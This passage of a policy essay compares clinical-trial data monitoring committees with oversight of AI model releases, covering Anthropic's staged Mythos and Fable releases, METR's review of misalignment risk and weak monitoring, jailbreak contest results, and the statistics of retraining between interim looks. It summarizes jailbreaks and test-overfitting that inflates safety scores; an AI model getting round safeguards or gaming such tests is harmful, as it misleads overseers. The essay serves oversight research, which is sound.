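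The committee's members are OpenAI directors, though, and they share responsibility for the organisation's success. The FDA would not want a sponsor's directors on a DMC. The committee also depends on briefings from the people whose work it judges, whereas a DMC has its own statistician to analyse the data. Outsiders can't easily tell how the committee has used its power. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. A DMC's closed minutes are also confidential, but only until the trial ends, when a regulator can read them.

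### METR and the embedded evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is much more independent of the companies it reviews. It has said it doesn't accept payment from them for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing goals their developer did not intend.

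METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to the safeguards or the training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. METR's conclusion is reassuring about the July models but much less so about later ones, because the main reason for it weakens as models become more capable.

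The review also shows why a reviewer needs confidential evidence. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review, published in October, covered the situation in July. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 in between, so the review could not have stopped that release. A DMC that reported three months after each interim look, while patients kept enrolling, would be of little use to those patients. METR's review could still influence the next release if Anthropic's management or customers took notice.

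The embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September should be much quicker. With access like an employee's, they can notice a problem while the company is still training a model. They will also understand the company's methods better than a visitor who reads a report. But they face the tension that the FDA describes between being well informed and being independent. People who work beside a team every day may come to share its assumptions or be reluctant to spoil a launch that their colleagues have spent months preparing.

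Embedded evaluators who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Unlike a trial sponsor that hasn't seen the data, these two executives can read the same test results as the evaluators and form their own view. They can therefore treat the evaluators' advice as a second opinion and set it aside more easily.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

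On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

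This is closer to a financial audit than to the work of a clinical trial's data monitoring committee, which judges the evidence about the drug itself. A financial auditor checks whether a company's controls and accounts are sound and doesn't decide what it should sell. An AI auditor might similarly confirm that an AI company runs its safety tests as described, without judging whether a particular model is safe enough to release. That work is useful because a sound release decision depends on reliable tests.

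The accord originally set no dates. The companies agreed on dates in early December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date.

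The companies may hire auditors a month before they settle the standards those auditors will check them against. That is reasonable if the auditors help make the standards demanding, but a poor arrangement if each company can adjust its standards to suit what its auditor is likely to find. A trial avoids this by fixing the charter and the analysis plan before anyone sees results. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could keep every promise that has a deadline and still release several models before its first audit report.

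The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarizes the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord allows, though, that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### The government's testing centre

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, under voluntary agreements with developers. The department renamed the center, formerly the AI Safety Institute, in June 2025 and made it the AI industry's main government contact for testing. Taxpayers fund the center, so it doesn't depend on developers for contracts.

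The centre depends on the administration, which wants American AI companies to grow quickly. Officials can change its leaders or its mission, as they did in 2025. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft in Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a section on the centre and a separate part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Depending on the wording, establishing the centre in law could make it harder for a future secretary of commerce to close the centre or dictate its findings.

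An executive order of 2 June 2026 expanded the government's role in reviewing models before release. Under the order, the government asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the framework that sets out the details is confidential.

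ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish that framework. The comparison with trials supports the request. A trial's interim results are secret while it runs, but the sponsor, the committee, the ethics boards and the FDA can all know the rules in advance. With a secret framework, outsiders can't tell which findings would worry officials, or whether officials applied the same standard to two competing companies. The government could publish the procedure and still withhold anything that would help an attacker, such as the test questions on biological weapons.

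### How the bodies compare

| Body | Who appoints and pays it | What it sees | When | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committee | The sponsor | Results by treatment arm | At planned looks during the trial | Nothing directly; it advises the sponsor |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's nonprofit board, from its own directors | Leaders' briefings on safety evaluations | Before major releases | A release |
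| METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic gave access; METR says it takes no payment for evaluations | The report and some unpublished examples | In October, on the risk as of July | Nothing |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic brings them in | About as much as an employee | During development | Nothing directly; executives decide |
| Accord auditors | Each company hires its own | Whether internal controls work | Hired by 31 December, with no date for finishing | Nothing directly; they report to a board committee |
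| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The federal government | Models that developers share | Often before release | Nothing |

A DMC's advice carries more force than an auditor's, although the table's last column alone makes a DMC look no stronger. A sponsor that ignores a DMC's safety recommendation may soon have to explain itself to a regulator with legal powers, while a US developer that ignores METR faces criticism. OpenAI's committee doesn't need a regulator's backing, but it is the closest of these bodies to the company it oversees.

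Who pays the reviewer also matters. The best evidence comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was actually over the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

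The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Judging whether a model might deceive its developer is also harder than measuring smoke, so an AI auditor has more room to be generous without quite lying. That makes a lenient auditor harder to catch, which strengthens the case for not letting developers choose their auditors. The six signatories could pay into a shared fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

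DMCs seem to stay independent even though the sponsor pays them, probably because their members are usually senior doctors and academics who earn most of their living elsewhere and value their reputations more than the fee. A young company that only audits AI and has six large potential customers would be in a weaker position, because it could lose a sixth of its market by annoying one of them.

The fourth premise therefore holds only partly. AI developers have begun to let outsiders see confidential evidence, and one has a committee with the formal power to halt a release. But none of these groups combines independence from the developer, timely access to evidence and a reliable way to get the developer to follow a decision to stop. In the clearest recent halt, Anthropic itself decided to pause general release of its advanced models.

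### Whether the law should allow a veto

The obvious remedy is to give a government agency the power to block a release, and the US administration briefly seemed open to this in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model was skilled at hacking, and in May the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the review of new AI models to drug approval. But the June order rejected licensing. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes the order's aims as promoting innovation, reducing burdensome regulation and protecting computer systems.

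Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). But that same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a legal power to block dangerous releases. The best argument for such a power is that, without it, a company that holds back a model on a reviewer's advice may lose customers to a rival that has no reviewer or ignores the one it has. A rule that binds every company reduces that risk. Drug companies accept long trials partly because their competitors have to run them too.

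Critics can reply that a leading company has an interest in expensive rules because it can afford them and a start-up can't. Lawmakers could meet this objection by applying the veto only to the most capable models, whose developers already spend enormous sums on computing. An agency would have to revise that threshold often, because methods improve and a cheaper model can soon match last year's best.

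Opponents of a veto also worry about delay. A 90-day review of Fable 5.2 would have lasted longer than the gap between the releases of Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The FDA usually aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application. At that pace, an AI model would be several versions out of date before anyone could use it. Supporters could propose a short legal deadline, after which a release may go ahead unless the agency has objected. They could also propose exempting small updates, though someone would have to decide which updates count as small.

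A more troubling objection is that a government could misuse the power. Officials might delay a model because its maker had criticised the president, or demand changes to its political answers as a condition of approval. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would reduce this danger but not remove it. A confidential framework like the present one would be a bad basis for a veto.

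Carpenter and Ezell compare the two fields in *An FDA for AI?* and raise different doubts, identifying four reasons approval regulation fits advanced AI badly. The product is hard to define. Nobody can put sensible probabilities on some of the harms. Those harms may spread beyond the people who use the product. Several organisations may also share responsibility for one system, since one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a service. Carpenter and Ezell want regulators to learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and from better tests first, but they don't rule out approval.

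Some of these problems have at least partial answers. An agency could approve a frozen version and require a new application for any change. Harms that spread to other people make a stronger case for checking before release, because the victims never chose to take the risk. Uncertainty about harms is more difficult, because a drug regulator can ask for a trial that measures deaths, but no comparable trial exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. An agency might block everything if it demanded proof of safety, or approve almost anything from a respected company if it accepted expert judgement.

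Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor that can stop an AI system. If the agency does nothing, a model that needs a licence stays off the market, but a model subject only to a power to stop goes on sale. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission a power to stop, which lets it require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

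A power to stop a product after release costs less than a licence requirement and is less likely to delay harmless products. It may be enough for harms that build up gradually. But a stop comes too late if the first week of use could do irreversible damage, or if the developer has published the weights, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. In those cases, the argument for a licence is stronger.

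A law could also copy what makes DMCs effective without creating a full approval system. It could require a developer to have an outside reviewer, and to tell the government within a few days if that reviewer recommended stopping a release. The government could then hold the release for a limited time while it reviewed the evidence, much as the FDA can pause a trial with a clinical hold. Most releases would involve no government decision. Someone other than the developer would need to appoint the reviewer, because developers would have a strong incentive to choose one who never recommends stopping.

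## Staged release as a series of interim decisions

Advice to stop a release protects only the people the release has not yet reached. The analogy's fifth premise is that AI releases, like trials, grow in steps that someone can halt. Some releases do, but the steps are often very uneven, and nobody can reverse the publication of a model's weights.

### What makes a stage

Four things define a stage: whom it exposes to the system, what the developer measures, what result would permit wider access, and whether the developer can undo the step. Without a measurement and a required result, a staged release is only a small release followed by a large one. If the developer can't undo a step, it has to find any serious fault before taking it.

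Companies also release products gradually for reasons unrelated to safety. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, customers who paid by use got full access at once. For subscribers, the plan at launch was to include the model at no extra cost until 22 June, then require credits until Anthropic had enough computing capacity to put it back into their subscriptions. Because the next stage depended on spare capacity, what Anthropic called a rollout "in stages" was not a staged release in the sense used here.

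A rollout that would stop after a bad safety result can look the same from outside as one that is only gradual, because both give more people access over time. A developer that is already adding users slowly could, with little extra work, set a safety standard that must be met before each addition.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's releases in the first half of 2026 show how far a real sequence fits this definition.

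| Date | System | Who got access | Basis for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Early version of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff | A 24-hour internal review |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Tests that showed a leap in hacking skill |
| Mid-April | Claude Opus 4.7, with new cyber safeguards | Everyone | Weaker hacking skills than Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations | Several weeks of work with the first partners |
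| 9 June | Claude Fable 5, with stronger safeguards | Everyone | Attempts by testers to break the safeguards |

The February review was the first of its kind that Anthropic had held before wide internal use of a model. No customer was involved, but a model can also damage its developer's own systems. In April the company decided against general release because of the model's hacking skills, although its scaling policy did not require this. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the alternative, which was to let organisations such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

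The company's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also scanned open-source projects with the model, and reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws the model rated as serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, only 75 had patches.

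Those figures show that the model helped defenders and that repairs were lagging behind discoveries. They are weak evidence about whether a general release would be safe, because the partners were vetted security teams with no reason to misuse the model. The release of Opus 4.7 provided better evidence, because it let Anthropic try new safeguards on the general public with a less dangerous model.

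Anthropic published its condition for wider release in advance, but without a numerical threshold. In April it said it needed safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs. In May it said no company had strong enough safeguards. On 2 June it repeated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed them. A week later it released Fable 5 and said its new safeguards were robust enough.

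That change is less surprising given that testing was already under way and Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. But without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards met the original standard or the company relaxed it.

The closest thing to a pass mark was Anthropic's expectation, published in the system card on release day, that the cyber safeguards would withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The card gives these results, among others.

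| Test | System attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two narrow jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private contest | Fable 5 | No jailbreaks in 2,000 submissions |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short hacking tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs, an outside tester | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | A method for exploiting a flaw in Firefox, which took five days to adapt to the launch safeguards |
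| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | Answers to single hacking questions within hours, and parts of longer tasks after about two more days |

The safeguards were clearly much stronger than the earlier ones. But Anthropic released the model while the institute was still testing, and the institute thought that changes to its method might yet succeed on complete tasks. A trial statistician would call this an interim result, and Anthropic acted on it as if it were final. A few days of testing can't show whether safeguards last much longer than that.

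The publicly released system, Fable 5, was also a new model, different from the one the partners had used. It shared its weights with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to the existing partners on the same day, and it passed most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) instead describes Anthropic as restricting "this model" and then releasing a public version less than three months later.

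Some of the earlier evidence still applied. The UK institute found that the new model performed much like Mythos Preview on its hacking tests. But on Anthropic's own Firefox test, the new model wrote a full working exploit in 88% of attempts, compared with 71% for Mythos Preview. A drug regulator would treat Fable 5 as a different product. The next section covers the statistical consequences of the change.

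### Switching off a hosted model

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It acted under export controls rather than any of the review arrangements in the previous section. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

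The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model, one that runs only on computers the developer controls, within hours. It also shows that halting access for everyone is cruder than halting it only for the people who should lose it. To pause access for one group, a developer must be able to identify that group beforehand. A halt also can't take back what people have already obtained from a model, such as code that an attacker has saved.

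A report from Amazon researchers prompted the directive. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this comparison, but it is the right one, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it gives attackers only what they can easily get elsewhere.

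Neither side had a rule to settle the argument, because nobody had agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a recall. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote afterwards that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but another company could not test itself against that standard. Anthropic then proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. Such a scale would be a reasonable harm rule if the parties agreed on it before the next release.

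The model that came back in July also had a new safeguard, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but stopped harmless coding requests more often.

### Publishing the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't switch those copies off, see how people use them or repair them. Fable 5's main protection was a set of separate programs that screen requests and responses on the developer's side, and someone running a private copy could leave such programs out. Refusals trained into the weights remain in the copies, but further training can remove them. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that downloaded copies lack that knowledge, although a determined group could train the model on the missing material.

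The best-known early staged release was that of GPT-2, a language model whose weights OpenAI published in four steps during 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so when it announced GPT-2 in February, it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August and the largest in November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. Each pause gave outsiders time to study the smaller versions. If they had found a problem, OpenAI could have withheld the next version, but it couldn't have withdrawn the weights it had already published.

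GPT-2 soon looked harmless, and some people concluded that OpenAI's caution about releasing it had been publicity. InfoQ (2026) found Reddit users making the comparison with GPT-2 when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Companies could answer some of that suspicion by publishing what result would change their decision to withhold a model.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could first offer the model only on its own computers, where it can still withdraw access. It would have to decide beforehand what result would keep the weights private, and run this stage long enough to detect such a result. Publication has to come after the equivalent of a trial's final analysis, because the developer can't close access once the weights are public. It can still use later findings to warn defenders or inform decisions about the next model.

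Public weights let researchers examine the model directly, and a hospital that depends on its own copy would not have lost it on 12 June. Publishing also adds little danger if equally capable models are already available. These are good reasons to publish many models, but publication is still irreversible, so they have to outweigh the risk before the developer publishes.

### How AI releases differ from trials

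A hosted release can therefore meet half of the fifth premise, because someone can halt it. The other half, gradual exposure, is less common. Access to Anthropic's most capable models went from about 50 organisations to about 200, and then, in a single day, to anyone who wanted Fable 5.

Smaller steps limit the damage from a fault, but they also make rare faults harder to find. Suppose that one day's use by one person has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a serious incident. A stage with 10,000 daily users for 30 days would produce 0.3 incidents on average, so the developer would have only a 26% chance of seeing one. With 100 million daily users, there would be about 100 incidents a day.

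A release stage gives weaker evidence than a trial of the same size because it usually has no control group. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. Most of that increase probably came from the better model, but the browser had also changed, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

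Harms are even harder to attribute to a particular release. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites an estimate that attacks by people using AI rose by 89% in a year, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If attacks rose again after a release, nobody could tell from the total how much that release had contributed.

Developers sometimes use control groups before release. In one test of whether Mythos 5 could help with new chemical weapons, seven chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet. Experts graded the plans made with the model significantly higher. The control group was very small, though, and such a test measures what a model could contribute to an attack, not how often people will attempt one.

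Patients in a trial consent after being told the risks, and they bear most of the harm from a bad drug. The victims of a cyberattack, however, may never have used the model that helped the attacker. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people, and a developer can't get consent from that many people before releasing a model.

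Harm to third parties is also harder to count. A trial's monitoring committee knows who is in each group and can ask hospitals who has died. An AI developer sees requests, but it rarely learns what someone did with the answer, and the victim rarely knows which model was involved. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests. That should help with hacking campaigns that last days or weeks, but 30 days of records won't cover harms that build up over months.

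Early users may also differ from later ones. Two months of testing by security engineers won't show how a model responds to a lonely teenager. Williams and Scurrell argue that developers generally test AI systems as if every user were a typical adult, citing a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. They want evaluators to set tests and warning thresholds for each stage of life, from early childhood to old age. They also want monitoring to continue after release, because dependence on a chatbot can take months to develop.

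Their framework is based on collected incidents and developmental psychology, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated its measures. Even so, a stage clearly provides direct evidence only about the kinds of people in it, so a developer that plans to admit teenagers or older people needs to include some of them in an earlier stage, with suitable protection.

Drug trials have a milder version of this problem, because their patients are often younger and healthier than the people who later take the drug. With AI, attackers can also choose when to act. Someone who finds a jailbreak during a small release has a reason to keep it secret until the model is more useful or more widely available.

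### Randomised access

A developer can create a control group by choosing at random who gets a new version first, while everyone else keeps the old one. Software companies already run such A/B tests, so this should take little extra work. If the developer draws the first group from everyone who will eventually get access, early users will resemble later ones.

This would work well for common problems that affect the users themselves, such as bad medical advice or a coding assistant that deletes files. Detecting rare problems requires very large groups. Suppose serious incidents affect 10 in every 100,000 users of the old version and 15 in every 100,000 users of the new one. With 100,000 people in each group, the expected Z is only about 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5% test, the developer would need nearly 800,000 people in each group.

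Randomised access would miss most harm to third parties. If an attacker in the first group breaks into a bank, the bank's customers may be in either group or neither, so comparing the groups would not detect the harm to them. Users also share what a model produces, which spreads its effects into the control group. A developer could randomise whole companies or cities to keep more of the sharing inside each group, but this would do little to capture harm from attacks that cross borders.

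The comparison also shows only whether the new version is worse than the old one. If both are unsafe, it may show no difference, so the developer still needs a fixed limit.

### A decision sheet for one widening

The following sheet is for an imaginary coding assistant that runs on its developer's computers. The developer has 1 million adult subscribers and wants to extend a new version from 50,000 of them to 500,000. It has already judged that the risk of a catastrophic attack is acceptable. It based that judgment on tests of the model's capabilities and safeguards, because no sample of ordinary use could settle the question.

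| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Exposed group | 50,000 subscribers, chosen at random, and anyone whom their use of the assistant could harm. Another 50,000 random subscribers keep the old version as a control group. |
| Outcome | The share of security-related requests to which the new version gives working help with an attack. Graders from outside the company judge one randomly chosen request per subscriber. |
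| Pass mark | Enough evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, with at most a 5% chance of false clearance. |
| Planned looks | Two. The version passes with 3 or fewer failures in the first 10,000 requests, or with 12 or fewer in all 20,000. |
| Harm rule | Return everyone to the old version after 16 or more failures in the first 10,000 requests, one confirmed attack that relied on the new version, or one jailbreak that works for many kinds of attack. Do the same if damage to users' files is clearly more common than in the control group (Z above 2 at either look). |
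| Who decides | The safety engineer on duty can order a halt alone. An outside reviewer recommends whether to widen access, and a named executive decides and must explain any disagreement in writing. |
| Undoing the step | The old version stays ready, so the developer can switch everyone back within an hour. The weights stay private. |

A version exactly at the limit has about a 4.4% chance of passing at one of the two looks. A version that fails at half the limit has about a 26% chance of passing at the first look and an 80% chance by the second. The harm rule requires less evidence, as it would in a trial. A version that fails at twice the limit has about an 84% chance of reaching 16 failures by the first look, while one at half the limit almost never would.

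Grading one request per subscriber keeps a few heavy users from dominating the sample, but it could miss someone who makes hundreds of attempts. So the developer also has to search all its traffic for attacks and jailbreaks, or it will have little evidence to apply the harm rule to.

Suppose the graders find 6 failures in the first 10,000 requests. That is too many to pass and too few to trigger a halt, so the stage continues. If they find 5 more in the next 10,000, the total is 11 and the version passes. The reviewer can then recommend extending it to 500,000 subscribers if nothing else has triggered the harm rule. If the total is 13 instead, the version fails and the other subscribers keep the old version. The developer can try to fix the fault, but the repaired model is a new version and needs a new sheet.

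## Why retraining between looks breaks the guarantee

A repaired model needs a new decision sheet because the results already collected come from the model it replaced. A drug company that altered its molecule halfway through a trial would also have to restart the trial. Drug companies rarely make such changes, but AI developers change their models all the time, so the analogy's sixth premise, that the product is the same at every look, is the hardest to meet.

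Regulators of medical software already face this difficulty. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* calls it "the update problem". Medical regulation developed around products that don't change, such as drugs. With software that can learn, a regulator has to decide whether to approve only the version it examined, which gives up later improvements, or to let the software keep learning, which exposes patients to risks that develop after approval.

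The FDA has cleared several devices with "locked" algorithms. According to *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms*, a locked algorithm doesn't change and gives the same result whenever it receives the same input. A language model with frozen weights may still give different answers to the same input, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. For such a model, "frozen" has to mean that the probability of each possible answer to a given input stays the same.

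### What alpha spending takes for granted

Alpha spending assumes that each batch of results is a new measurement of the same thing, which in a trial is the drug's effect. The null hypothesis is a claim about that effect, so if it is true, it is true for every batch. The statistician can therefore add the batches together and calculate how often the running total would cross the boundary by chance. The information fraction is also based on the assumption that all the evidence concerns that one effect.

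Retraining changes what the developer is measuring. The new version has its own failure rate, so the developer is now testing a different null hypothesis. Results from before the change measure only the old version's rate.

The five-look plan described earlier shows what happens if a developer retrains a model but keeps counting the old results. The plan requires fewer than one harmful response per 1,000 risky requests. Suppose a version has 28 failures in its first 40,000 requests, one too many to clear, and the developer retrains it before grading the last 10,000. The plan allows 37 failures in total, so the new version may have 9. A version exactly at the limit would have 9 or fewer about 46% of the time, and a version 20% over the limit would do so 24% of the time. A 5% test of the new version on its own 10,000 requests would allow only 4 failures. The plan allows 5 more because the old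 version's failure rate was below the limit.

Retraining also leaves the information fraction without a clear value. If the developer sets it at 80% before the last batch, the calculation counts 40,000 requests that the new version never answered. Zero is accurate, but the new version then needs its own plan and its own alpha. If every version gets a new 5%, the chance of a false positive across the whole sequence is no longer limited to 5%.

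Earlier test results can also stop applying even if the company has not retrained the model. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) considers companies that build a language model into their own products. The model's supplier may release a new version, or someone at the company may edit the instructions or documents that the model consults. Any of these changes can alter the product's behaviour without a visible change to its code, so a hospital using the product might not know that the test results are out of date.

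### Passing by luck

Suppose a developer throws out the old results and tests every version from scratch. It uses the simplest gate, 299 new risky requests with no failures allowed, which a version with a 1% failure rate passes about 5% of the time. Suppose also that retraining never helps, so every version fails exactly 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of k versions passes is

1 − (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹)ᵏ

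| Versions tested | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

The developer may be honest. It tests a version, sees a failure, tries to fix the model and tests again with new requests. Each test has the advertised 5% error rate, but the developer keeps trying until a version passes, and with enough attempts a version will probably pass.

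The chance of error is higher with five versions (22%) than with five uncorrected looks at one drug (14%), because tests of separate versions on new requests share no data.

Drug companies also get a new alpha for each new trial, and a company that tested enough useless drugs would eventually have one pass by luck. But a large trial is expensive and takes years, which limits the number of attempts. An AI developer may be able to run 299 automated tests in minutes, so it should count every version it would have released after a pass as an attempt, including those that failed.

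### Learning the test

If the developer reuses the old requests, the 5% error rate no longer holds even for a single test. A model that fails 1% of risky requests would fail about three in a test of 299. If engineers train the model to refuse those three and nothing else changes, the next version gets a perfect score on the same test but still fails about 1% of other risky requests. One round of retraining thus raises the chance of false clearance from 5% to nearly 100%. This is the worst case, since some of the improvement usually carries over to similar requests.

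Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, explain that developers reuse test data because every modification might make a model worse and so needs testing, but collecting new data for every small or rapid change may be impractical. Statisticians can make reuse safe, for example by revealing only rounded scores and requiring stronger evidence as the number of modifications grows. The standard correction for repeated testing is too strict when most modifications are improvements or closely resemble one another.

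### Small declines that add up

Even if a developer tests each version on new requests and no version passes by luck, the model can still become much worse. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and the developer accepts any new version that is at most one percentage point worse than the last. If ten versions in a row each lose the full point, the tenth refuses only 89%. The failure rate has risen from 1% to 11%, although every version met the rule.

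A good noninferiority test would usually reject a version that declined by the full allowance, but versions with smaller declines can pass. Suppose the allowance is one percentage point, the old version fails 1% of the time, and the new one fails 1.5% of the time. If the developer tests each on 5,000 requests at the 5% level, the new version passes about 73% of the time. With 10,000 requests each, it passes about 94% of the time. More data makes this problem worse because the decline really is smaller than the allowance, and a larger test correctly confirms that more often.

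Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. The name comes from drug development, where it can happen if each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one that passed. A fixed limit on the failure rate would stop the decline at that limit. But if a model's failure rate had fallen well below the limit, later versions could still lose all of that improvement.

### Six approval policies

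Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how bio-creep might affect medical software. The FDA had recently suggested that a company could release updates without asking the agency each time if it described its expected changes in advance and agreed on a procedure for checking them. The proposal did not specify the procedure, so they compared six possible policies.

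The simulated software classified each patient as having a disease or not. Its sensitivity was the share of ill patients it identified, and its specificity was the share of healthy patients it cleared. A new version was acceptable if it improved on at least one of these measures and was no more than five percentage points worse on the other. The simulated company could propose any change, including a harmful one.

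In one simulation, the company kept proposing slightly worse software. Each proposal lost 2.5 points on either sensitivity or specificity and gained 1.25 on the other, and the company alternated which one lost. Each trade could look reasonable, but after two of them the software was worse on both measures. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average of sensitivity and specificity at the end.

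| Policy | Which new versions it approves | After steady decline | After ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 79% | 70% |
| Blind | All | Useless | 71% |
| Reset | Those acceptable compared with the last approved version | 72% | 80% |
| Baseline | Those acceptable compared with the original | 78% | 75% |
| BAC | Those acceptable compared with every approved version, with a limit on bad approvals | 78% | 80% |
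| BABR | As BAC, but proven improvements earn more room for error | 78% | 80% |

Bio-creep occurred consistently under the Reset policy when the proposed changes got steadily worse. Reset approved about nine changes over 200 steps. In its worst 15-step window, it averaged 1.2 bad approvals. A bad approval means accepting a version that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved one. BAC and BABR approved about one change each and made no bad approvals in 50 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could still be up to about 6% of runs.

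The Baseline policy resisted the steady decline but did badly in the simulation where quality went up and down. Once the software had improved, versions worse than the current one could still beat the original, so Baseline approved them. Reset did slightly better than BAC and BABR in that simulation, so its weakness appears mainly when proposals keep getting worse.

AI safety could decline in the same way. A developer might loosen a safeguard to reduce needless refusals, then make the model cheaper, then loosen another safeguard. Each change would have a real benefit but make the model slightly less safe, much like the trades in the simulation.

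BAC (bad approval count) still uses alpha spending, but separately for each candidate. A candidate stays frozen while data about it accumulates, so the usual calculation works. The policy compares the candidate with the approved versions one at a time, starting with the oldest, and rejects it as soon as it fails a comparison. To be approved, a bad candidate must wrongly pass the first comparison it ought to fail. Limiting the chance of that one error is enough, so the comparisons don't have to split the alpha.

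In the simulations, BAC limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 steps. Over 200 steps, that limit would allow about 2.7 bad approvals. A single limit for the entire future would be stricter, but the policy would eventually use up its alpha and be unable to approve anything.

BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) eases this by restoring some alpha whenever a version proves better than an earlier benchmark. Each new drug trial similarly gets a new alpha, but under BABR the company must first show an improvement.

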